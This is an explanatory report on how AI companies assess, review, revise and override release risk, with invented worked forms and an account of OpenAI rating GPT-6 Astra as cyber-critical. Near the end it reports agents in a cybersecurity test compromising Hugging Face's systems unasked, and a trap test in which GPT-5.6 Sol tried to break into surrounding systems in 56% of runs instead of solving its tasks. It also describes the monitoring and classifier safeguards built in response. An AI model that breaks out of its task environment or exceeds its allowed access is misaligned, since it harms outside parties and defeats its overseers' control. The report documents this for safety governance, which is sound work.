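# How AI companies assess risk before a release, and how those assessments are revised and overridden

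## What a pre-release review is and who takes part in it

A pre-release risk assessment is a document that describes the harm an AI system could do once people outside the company can use it, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and what reduces it. Staff usually write it in the weeks or months before a release. The review is the process in which other people in the company check the assessment, challenge it and pass it to someone with the authority to decide whether to release the system.

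In an invented example, a company has built a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and plans to open it to the public in three weeks. A product manager writes the assessment, which covers who will use the chatbot, what for, and what could go wrong. Her team has put 500 test questions to it, and 15 of the answers gave too high a dose for a child. She proposes a filter that blocks questions about children's doses. A reviewer from a separate group tests the filter and finds that it misses questions from parents who write "my six-year-old" instead of "child". He writes that too high a dose could put a child in hospital, calls the risk severe, and advises the company to wait until the filter works. The head of the review group agrees and sends the assessment to the executive in charge of the product, who delays the release by two weeks. The team repairs the filter, the reviewer tests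 it again, and the executive approves a release to 2,000 invited users. A committee of the board hears about it at its next quarterly meeting.

### Models, products and kinds of release

The medicines chatbot is a product that runs on a model, the trained program that turns a question into an answer. One model can serve many products, and the company selling a product has often bought the model from another company. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) adds a layer between models and products, called platform services, which outside developers use to build their own products on a model. Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-2 appears at all three levels. It is a model, developers can reach it through a platform called Foundry, and the public uses it inside Bing Image Creator.

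Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Microsoft used different safeguards for the model, the platform and the consumer product. It removed violent and abusive pictures from the model's training data, added filters for requests and results on the platform, and set up automated checks on each finished picture in the consumer product. A reviewer who looked only at the model would miss the safeguards on the platform and in the product. The reviewer would also miss new dangers, because a product can give a model abilities that it lacks by itself. For example, a model that is part of an agent can carry out tasks in several steps and take actions such as sending emails.

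Some systems go through review twice. Microsoft (2023) described two reviews of a powerful new model. The first was by a safety board it shared with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The second was Microsoft's own and covered the model as it worked inside a particular product.

A release makes a system available to people outside the company, whether to fifty testers or to everyone. Internal use, by the company's own staff, comes earlier and is not a release. It still carries risks, because an agent working inside a company can damage its systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal use and external use as separate stages with separate protections.

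The first people outside a company to use a new system are often invited testers, in what companies tend to call a private preview. In a staged release, the company then lets in more people in planned steps, ending with general availability, when any customer can use the system. Microsoft first offered its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to a select group of customers, tested it more broadly, and opened a public preview in August 2026. Its office agent Copilot Cowork went to members of an early-access programme in late March 2026 and became generally available in June. Microsoft said it released Cowork gradually to limit exposure while the team gathered feedback and checked that the safeguards worked in real use.

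A system has been released if outsiders can use it, even if it has an experimental label such as "preview", "beta", "test" or "experiment". The label does not determine how many people use the system or how much harm they could suffer.

The risk of a release depends on the kind of access people get as well as how many people get it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or API (a connection that lets other software use the model), downloadable, and fully open. A company that hosts a chatbot can watch how people use it and switch it off. It cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, and those people can retrain their copies to stop them refusing requests. Reviewers therefore have to test for the access that users will get. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*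 (2025), testers should retrain the model if the company plans to release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

### Findings, ratings, recommendations and decisions

In the medicines case, the reviewer made a finding, rated it and added a recommendation, and the executive made the decision. Accounts of real disputes often blur the finding, rating, recommendation and decision. The distinction matters because a person can change one without changing the others.

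A safety framework is a company's published rules on which capabilities it tests for and what must be in place before release. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has a separate step for each of the four. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the company says stronger safeguards are needed. Residual risk is the risk that remains once those safeguards are in place.

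| | In the medicines case | Under the rules of OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding**: what the system does or could do, with the evidence | The filter misses questions that lack the word "child" | Test results go into a Capabilities Report, evidence on safeguards into a Safeguards Report |
| **Rating**: how serious the risk is | Severe | An internal group judges whether the model has reached a threshold and how much residual risk there is |
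| **Recommendation**: whether to go ahead | Wait until the filter works | The same group recommends release, more testing, or different safeguards or conditions |
| **Decision**: what the company does | Wait, then release to 2,000 people | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides |

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. Two people can read the same test results and rate the risk differently, especially when the results are unclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets new legal requirements, reports that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. A less cautious company could have rated the models below the threshold based on the same results.

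A risk rating is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it accounts for safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal to bring methods from older industries into AI companies, recommends a register that rates each risk before and after safeguards. The children's doses would be rated severe before safeguards and, with a working filter, perhaps minor after them. Quoting only one rating can make the same product look reckless or harmless.

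Reviewers make comparisons after they rate a model's risk and before they make a recommendation. When OpenAI's internal group judges whether safeguards are good enough, for example, OpenAI has it consider the risk that other companies' released models already pose. The group can also propose different conditions for the release instead of simply recommending for or against it.

The person who decides may then weigh matters outside the reviewers' job, such as cost or a competitor's plans. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. People can use such a record to check later whether the decision is still justified.

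Companies disagree on whether reviewers should make recommendations. When Google's reviewers advised against releasing the chatbot Bard in 2023, the head of their group held that they were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

### What each participant can and cannot do

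The **product team** builds the system and commonly writes the first draft of the assessment and runs the first tests. The team can add safeguards, narrow the product's scope or drop a feature. It knows the system best but also has the most to gain from releasing it on time, which is a good reason for someone else to check its work.

A product team's first answers can determine how closely its product is reviewed. At Microsoft, staff answer a small set of factual questions about a new product, and an automated process then sends them the requirements that fit its level of risk. Uses that could cause serious injury, restrict human rights or affect someone's legal status or life opportunities go to a special review with the company's Office of Responsible AI. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, about ten every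 working day, and supported more than 450 of the special reviews. Senior executives can hardly read that many assessments, so much depends on whether the opening questions identify the right cases. Microsoft has added quality checks on that step.

A **reviewer** can question the findings, ask for more tests and recommend a course of action. Whether a reviewer can also stop a release depends on the company's rules. At OpenAI, the reviewing body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides unclear cases about whether the framework applies to a model, judges whether the model has reached a threshold, and can order deeper testing. It can advise on a release but cannot stop it. OpenAI says its leadership may decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster".

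The **head of the review group** decides the group's view and passes it on. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decision the group needs, and so has a good deal of influence over what the chief executive reads. But the chief executive, or the chief executive's delegate, appoints both the chair and the members, who serve for one year and may be reappointed.

An **executive** can release the system, delay it, limit it or cancel it, and in doing so accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. At OpenAI, the **board** of directors can overturn the executive's decision or order a different course.

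In practice, a board sees few releases closely. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs a board committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can demand further reports, but it starts from what the people it oversees choose to present. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that managers at every level have reasons to report good news, and that those at the top may learn only a small fraction of what they need to know. Microsoft has a council of senior executives between its reviewers and its board, with quarterly oversight meetings. Its responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a board committee.

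OpenAI's division of roles dates from April 2025, and the company referred readers back to it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) announced that document on 28 May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* by August.

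Older industries separate these roles more strictly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes that AI companies do the same by appointing a chief risk officer, who runs the review process and challenges the other executives but does not make the risky decisions. Someone who did both would be likely to put deadlines ahead of risk. The framework also calls for **auditors**, who check whether the review process works. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board because reporting to management would mean judging their own bosses. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) traces the profession back to the 1930s.

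On paper, AI companies have few formal structures for governing risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on risk governance, and the median score was 20%. None of the companies had a central function coordinating all its risk management, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a dedicated officer for its safety framework, and it was unclear whether that officer made decisions or advised the people who did. Because the scores are based on the frameworks, a company with good unpublished procedures could govern risk better than its score suggests.

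**Outside assessors** sometimes take part too. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement.

### Two kinds of assessment

An impact assessment, such as the one for the medicines chatbot, starts from the product's intended uses, the people it affects and the ways it could harm them.

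The other kind of review starts with a model's dangerous capabilities. Reviewers test whether the model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon, and if so, they determine which safeguards it needs. Companies usually publish some of the results in a system card, a public report released with the model.

A system can do well in a review for catastrophic harms and badly in the product team's tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI deals with lesser harms elsewhere. If the product team's tests repeatedly found that a system gave the wrong dose for a child, that error would still fall outside the framework.

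### Revision, overruling and bypassing

A revision is a change to an assessment, or to the rules it applies, made before or after the release decision. Suppose the head of the review group in the medicines case thinks most parents will check the packet, and lowers the rating from severe to moderate before the executive sees it. That is a revision whether or not the head is right about parents. Many revisions are ordinary corrections, but this one is a problem because the executive may never learn that the reviewer rated the risk severe.

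To overrule a reviewer, the person deciding must know what the reviewer advised. Suppose the assessment reaches the executive unchanged and she reads the advice to wait, but she releases the chatbot to everyone on the planned date because a competitor is about to release its own. She has overruled the reviewer, though she may well have broken no rule, since at many companies the reviewers' advice isn't binding.

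Bypassing means releasing a system without a review that the company's own rules require. A month after the release, say, the product team lets the chatbot read photographs of prescriptions. The rules require a new review of any significant feature, but the team calls the change a small update and switches it on. This differs from rejecting the reviewers' advice, because the team never asked for it.

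Whether a release counts as a bypass depends on what the rules require. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the chief executive to approve a model without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so doing that alone would not be a bypass. Releasing a model covered by the framework without running the required tests would be a bypass.

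## Assessing a product by its uses and possible harms

To write an impact assessment, a product team describes the system and its intended uses, then lists the people affected and the ways the system could fail or be misused. The team then rates each harm by severity and likelihood, assigns safeguards, states the risk that remains, and sends sensitive cases to a higher reviewer.

Microsoft has published a version of its assessment form, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022). It has five sections, and a team repeats the second for every intended use. The form belongs to the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI. The 2022 version of the Standard required an assessment for every AI system early in development, typically when the team was defining the product vision, so the team's initial answers are mostly forecasts. Microsoft also wants the assessment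 updated at least once a year, whenever the team adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

### Filling in the form

An intended use is one the team designs and tests for. For each one, the team records who will use the system, for what task and where. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) describes a method in which team members list every use they can think of, however outlandish, and sort the list into intended uses, misuse and unsupported uses. An unsupported use is a foreseeable one that the team neither designed nor tested for.

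Microsoft's example is a hypothetical system that predicts how long each hospital patient will stay. Its intended uses are allocating beds and scheduling nurses' shifts. An insurer could use the predictions to refuse to pay for a longer stay, which is an unsupported use. An employee could hack the system to change the shifts, which is misuse.

The team next lists the people affected, using ten prompts. Six cover people who deal with the system directly, such as users, attackers and the people it makes predictions about, and four cover people outside it, such as bystanders and relatives. The team writes down possible benefits and harms for each group. In the hospital example, the team notices that poorer patients may have gone home early in the past because they could not afford to stay. A model trained on their records could predict short stays for poorer patients even when they are very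 ill, and they could lose a bed as a result.

The form has a separate part for failure and misuse. Microsoft wants teams to consider both false alarms and missed detections. A web filter, for example, might block a safe site, so that its owner loses visitors, or miss a dangerous one and expose users to malicious content. Microsoft suggests that teams look for possible misuse by thinking like a hacker and imagining a very negative news story about the system.

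The team then lists all the harms in one table and writes a possible safeguard beside each. Many safeguards come from the Standard's 17 goals, each of which has requirements. For the poorer patients, the team would compare the system's performance for them with its performance for others, and reconsider the design if it found a gap. If a harm still lacks a safeguard, the team discusses it with likely reviewers. The form has no box for residual risk, so a reader has to infer it from the gaps in the table.

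Finally, the team checks whether any use or misuse calls for special review by the Office of Responsible AI, for example because it could cause serious injury. Before the team moves on, its product or program manager must at least check that the assessment is complete, but need not check that it is correct. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a later form, opens with a warning that an assessment cannot certify a system as completely safe or fair. One of its stated purposes is to add items to the developers' list of work.

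### Rating severity and likelihood

Microsoft's 2022 template has no field for scoring how severe or likely a harm is. The closest it comes is to include a question about whether failure would be more likely, or do more damage, for marginalised groups. An executive who reads a table of ten unrated harms cannot tell which one the team thinks should delay the release. The omission is defensible because a team has few test results early in development, so any score would be a guess.

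*Responsible AI for Generative Models* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023) lists scale, severity, likelihood and the ability to mitigate among the things Google's reviewers considered. Scale is how widely a harm spreads, and severity is how badly it hurts each person it reaches. A chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong may kill someone even if it rarely makes that mistake, while one that often gets football scores wrong does little harm.

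A common method is to score each harm's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. This makes harms easy to compare, but a trivial harm that happens constantly (1 × 5) gets the same result as a deadly one that almost never happens (5 × 1). A careful assessment therefore shows both scores beside the result.

Companies may assign safety testing and severity rating to different people. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) describes four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. One handled safety testing before release, and another classified the severity of reported failures. The person who rates a failure may therefore never have seen it happen.

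### A worked form for a general chatbot

In this invented case, a company plans to release a general chatbot to the public. A tester asks how soon she can fly home after a scuba dive, and the chatbot answers "four hours". Divers normally wait at least 12 hours, because the low pressure in an aircraft cabin can make nitrogen in the body form bubbles, which can paralyse or kill. The team fills in the form for this hazard.

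| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and intended uses | General chatbot for adults, on web and phone; answers everyday questions, drafts text, summarises documents |
| People affected | The diver, diving companions, instructors, rescuers, relatives |
| Unsupported use | Planning a real dive |
| Misuse | Asking how to get past a dive shop's medical questions |
| Failure | Wrong answers about flying after a dive, speed of ascent or depth |
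| Severity | 5: death or permanent injury |
| Likelihood | 2: more than one case in ten years, but less than one a year |
| Rating before safeguards | 5 × 2 = 10, moderate |
| Safeguards | A filter that recognises diving questions and a fixed reply that refers the user to a diving instructor |
| Residual risk | 5 × 1 = 5, low |
| Higher review | Yes: the chatbot could cause serious physical injury |

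The company rates scores up to 5 as low, 6 to 12 as moderate and above 12 as high. A likelihood of 1 means less than one case in ten years, and a likelihood of 3 means one to ten cases a year.

The team bases the likelihood score on a short calculation. It expects 200 million conversations in the first year, and expects one in 20,000 of them, or 10,000 in total, to concern diving safety. In tests, 12 of 400 answers about diving (3%) were dangerous. The team assumes that 10% of the people who get a dangerous answer will act on it without checking, and that 1% of those will suffer a serious injury.

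10,000 × 3% × 10% × 1% = 0.3 serious injuries a year

That is about one every three years. With the filter on, 2 of 400 answers are dangerous, and the estimate falls to 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years.

A reviewer questions the 10% estimate. The team was picturing a curious person at a desk, or a diver with an instructor nearby. But the company is about to advertise the chatbot as a travel companion, and people may ask the question on the boat, with a flight booked for that evening. She thinks half of them would act on the answer.

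| Share who act on a dangerous answer | Before safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 injuries a year; 5 × 2 = 10, moderate | 0.05 injuries a year; 5 × 1 = 5, low |
| 50% | 1.5 injuries a year; 5 × 3 = 15, high | 0.25 injuries a year; 5 × 2 = 10, moderate |

Both rows describe the same chatbot with the same test results. The disagreement is about what users do, so more testing of the chatbot could not settle it. A manager who disliked the high rating could change it back to moderate by editing one percentage.

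The low residual rating is also uncertain because the failure rate was estimated from only 400 answers. Two failures in 400 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.8%, and at that rate the residual risk would be moderate even if only 10% of people acted on the answer.

The assumption doesn't affect whether the case goes to a higher reviewer, because Microsoft escalates any case in which use of the system could result in significant physical injury, however unlikely. A general chatbot that answers questions about diving, medicines or electrical wiring will almost always meet that condition.

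### Higher reviewers at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft handled more than 1,900 of these sensitive cases between 2019 and mid-2026, nearly a quarter of them in the final year. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features. The company has also rebuilt its Standard. Core requirements now apply to every model, platform service and application, while scenario requirements apply only to products with a particular feature, such as the ability to act as an agent.

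One of the sensitive cases was Copilot Health, a part of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot where people can add medical records and data from wearable devices. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two risks in particular, answers without a credible source and answers that lacked context. For example, a user with a sore calf may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States. In its published account, Microsoft describes the risks and safeguards but gives no ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk the company thought remained.

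Google organised its reviews around its AI Principles, a 2018 charter, and relied more on past decisions. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page outline, describes four stages: intake, analysis, adjustment and decision. Reviewers apply precedents as courts do, and new decisions can become precedents. This helps similar products get similar treatment, though a poor early decision can shape later ones. According to the outline, the reviewers themselves decide whether Google should pursue an application, unless several products might be affected, in which case a council of senior executives decides. The head of the review group claimed much less power for her reviewers in the dispute over Bard.

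The number of reviews grew quickly once Google began putting generative AI into its products. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 for the year, over twice as many as before. In one case, reviewers weighed the danger of deepfakes against the value of realistic pictures of people to small businesses, and agreed to release the technology with filters and strict testing. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of models, while applications go through central expert reviews and their own forums.

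Both companies were already running reviews when *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework for auditing a company's AI internally, from start to finish. Auditors would define the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on the results, producing a written record at each stage.

### The people who do the work

A reviewer who challenges a team's 10% figure has to persuade people who have a release date to meet. To study how such efforts fare, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most were current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology and consulting firms with at least about 6,000 employees. Four worked in machine learning without a responsible-AI focus and gave the other side's view.

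Colleagues were mostly friendly and happy to help the ethics workers, but the workers lacked authority and resources. Their companies prioritised product launches, so a concern that might delay one could go unaddressed. Managers rewarded measurable results, and a harm that never happened is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also cut the workers off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. People who raised problems anyway took a personal risk, and those from marginalised backgrounds suffered most. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that were never implemented.

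The researchers approached more than 150 people, but non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers kept many of them out of the sample. The study also dates from about 2022, before most of the rush to release chatbots.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review, covers 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. It suggests that awareness had grown, the work had become more routine, and companies were using more toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often did not fit the product they were working on.

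Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, yet they report these problems plainly. However, interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies they reviewed, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know a lot about how reviewers experience their work and much less about whether impact assessments prevent harm.

### A product without a fixed list of uses

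A team can examine both of the hospital system's intended uses, but a general chatbot has as many uses as its users can think of. Diving appeared on the worked form only because a tester happened to ask about it. Microsoft's 2022 guide recommends listing "one or a few examples" for a technology that people could use in many settings. This keeps the form manageable, but if diving isn't one of the examples, nobody rates the risk.

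Defenders of impact assessments can reply that a team should list kinds of harm instead of topics. One entry for "wrong advice about physical danger" would cover diving, climbing and medicines. Google has such a framework, which bars the same types of harmful content across all its generative AI products. Microsoft's scenario requirements also don't rely on a list of topics. For example, its new policy on sensitive interactions covers products that combine open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation, and sets limits meant to prevent emotional entanglement.

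This answers much of the objection, but someone still has to test the safeguard on particular topics. A filter for physical danger that works for climbing and medicines may still fail for diving. The filter in the medicines case had a similar gap, since it missed parents who wrote "my six-year-old".

The defenders also reply that a company can find out what people use a chatbot for. Microsoft has analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations, with identifying details removed. In its usage data, health is the most common subject on phones, and nearly one in five health conversations involves the user's own symptoms. Copilot Health was a response to this demand, and its narrower purpose makes it much easier to assess than a general chatbot.

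Usage data reveal common uses well, but they reveal rare ones late. Suppose the company in the diving example first invites 2,000 people, who have 20 conversations each. About two of those 40,000 conversations would concern diving safety, with about a 6% chance that at least one contained a dangerous answer. A sample of 37.5 million conversations would include nearly 1,900 about diving safety, but by then the chatbot would be in wide public use.

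Staff also have to notice the problems that appear in testing. Microsoft (2023) described extensive testing of its Bing chatbot before the limited preview, including by testers who behaved like ordinary users. Yet Semafor found a complaint on a Microsoft forum from an earlier trial in India, where the chatbot had told a user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, had said there was no negative feedback of this type but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft said that lessons from India had informed its work on the new Bing.

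Even a good list of common uses is little help in assessing the most extreme harms, because a single user may be enough to cause them. A company worried that its model could help someone build a biological weapon can test for that ability directly and compare the result with a capability threshold.

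## Assessing a model by its dangerous capabilities

A safety framework turns that comparison into a procedure. The company names a severe harm, such as an attack with a known pathogen, and works out what ability a model would need to make that harm much more likely. This ability is the capability threshold, and staff test new models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough before releasing it. A model below the threshold needs no special safeguards against that harm.

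Assessing a model by its dangerous capabilities suits general-purpose models because nobody has to guess what users will ask. But the company looks only for dangers it has already listed.

### OpenAI's categories and levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability in its *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. To be tracked, a capability must meet five conditions. Testers must be able to measure it, and there must be a plausible route from it to harm. The harm must be severe, it must be new in the sense that people could not cause it in the same way without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to put right.

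The measurement condition excludes some serious dangers from the list. OpenAI puts several of these, such as a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, in a second group called research categories. Research categories have no High or Critical level, though some affect what OpenAI must show about a model that is dangerous in other ways.

Each tracked category has two thresholds.

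| | High: makes an existing route to severe harm much easier | Critical: opens a route with no precedent |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human help |
| **Cybersecurity** | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
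| **AI self-improvement** | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage from inside the company. A model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. This rule was at issue in a 2026 complaint about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

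When OpenAI published these levels in April 2025, it had not worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model. The framework required the company to halt further development of such a model until it had specified a standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, pointed out this gap and how little detail the framework gave about the tests.

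The document OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far lower than the *Preparedness Framework*'s. The document also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks, though OpenAI calls most of its work on these two exploratory.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, gives the results of four such tests for the High level in biology. In one, the model had to find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures that scientists had written up from their own work. Astra scored 48.4%. The score to beat was 36.4%, which only the top fifth of a group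 of experts with PhDs had exceeded. Astra beat the set score on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

One of those three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, well below the 80% threshold. But it had refused to answer many of them, and a model may be able to answer a question it refuses. OpenAI therefore counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%. This was a cautious choice, and it shows that applying a numerical threshold can still involve judgement.

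The Safety Advisory Group receives the scores in the Capabilities Report but does not have to follow them. If the group is still unsure, it can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or attacks by human experts. In 2025 the group found that two reasoning models had not reached the High level in any category, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*.

If the model has reached a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This sets out the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI lists the kinds of claim it can make in such a report. It can claim that the model will not give dangerous help to a malicious user, that monitors will catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the model might cause harm by itself, the company can claim, for instance,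 that it follows instructions reliably or cannot act on the outside world. Staff are supposed to choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and a pass mark for it.

OpenAI wants the group's requests for more evidence or safeguards to be targeted and cause as little disruption as possible while still dealing with the risk. This is reasonable to ask of advisers, but it also makes them partly responsible for keeping the release on schedule.

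After the leadership has decided, the board's Safety and Security Committee can intervene. OpenAI's earlier update on its safety practices gave the committee authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The framework does not require the committee's approval for a release, so the release goes ahead unless the committee or the full board intervenes.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. A researcher who suspects that the company released a model against the group's advice can use this to try to find out.

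OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Outsiders learn about these assessments mainly from the system card. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and the reasons for the decision, with redactions where necessary. The Astra card came out on the day of the release, so it could inform users, but outside experts could not use it to object to the safeguards beforehand.

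### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together, after comments from inside and outside the company. At OpenAI, the chief executive or one delegate decides. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that relies on periodic Risk Reports, which explain how its models' capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards relate to each other, and the overall level of risk.

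Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind can release a model that has reached a misuse threshold to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) is adequate. The wording does not identify who makes that judgement, although Google has since described a forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases.

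The three companies ask for similar evidence but make different people responsible for accepting it. OpenAI's rules are the most specific about who advises and who decides. Anthropic's 2024 rule had the advantage of requiring a second senior person to put their name to the conclusion.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It based this judgement on tests from the previous few days and the views of experts. By 1 September, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release and was confident that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first model to receive the rating.

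A model reaches that level if it can either exploit unknown flaws or carry out new kinds of attack, the two conditions in the table above. To meet the first, it must work without human help and be able to build attacks at every level of severity. OpenAI did not state which condition Astra had met, but its summary of the finding and most of the evidence closely match the first.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. This was the most striking score but also the least reliable, because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to attack the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and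 also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas, so that any success would be its own. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had broken out of the browser's protective sandbox, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It took less than 12 hours to turn an unknown flaw in the operating system into a way to gain privileges that an ordinary user should not have.

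Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier.

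These results leave little doubt that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. It is less clear whether it could do so in "many" critical systems, because OpenAI's own expert trials covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough, and it chose the stricter rating even though that meant more work and delay. This makes the rating more credible than a lenient one would have been on the same evidence.

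### The safeguards

OpenAI planned for two dangers. A malicious user could direct Astra to attack something, or Astra could do so without anyone asking.

The second danger had already materialized earlier in 2026, when agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident shaped its safeguards. During development, OpenAI encrypted the model's files, isolated its work from the internet more strictly and monitored everything it did with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alarm of the most serious kind is false, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

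For the public release, OpenAI added several layers against misuse:

- It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, with a stricter setting for accounts that look risky.
- Classifiers look for signs of a harmful answer in the model's internal activity and in the conversation. A second model then reviews suspicious content and can block it.
- OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse.
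- Only vetted users get the most advanced cybersecurity help.

Astra will do much more for users OpenAI has vetted. Some defenders need to build a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such requests by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved defenders. Preventing misuse by people with this access depends much less on refusals and much more on whether OpenAI has approved the right people and would notice a stolen account.

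OpenAI relied mainly on training to prevent unauthorised action by the model, and used monitoring as a second layer. It tested the training with a trap based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

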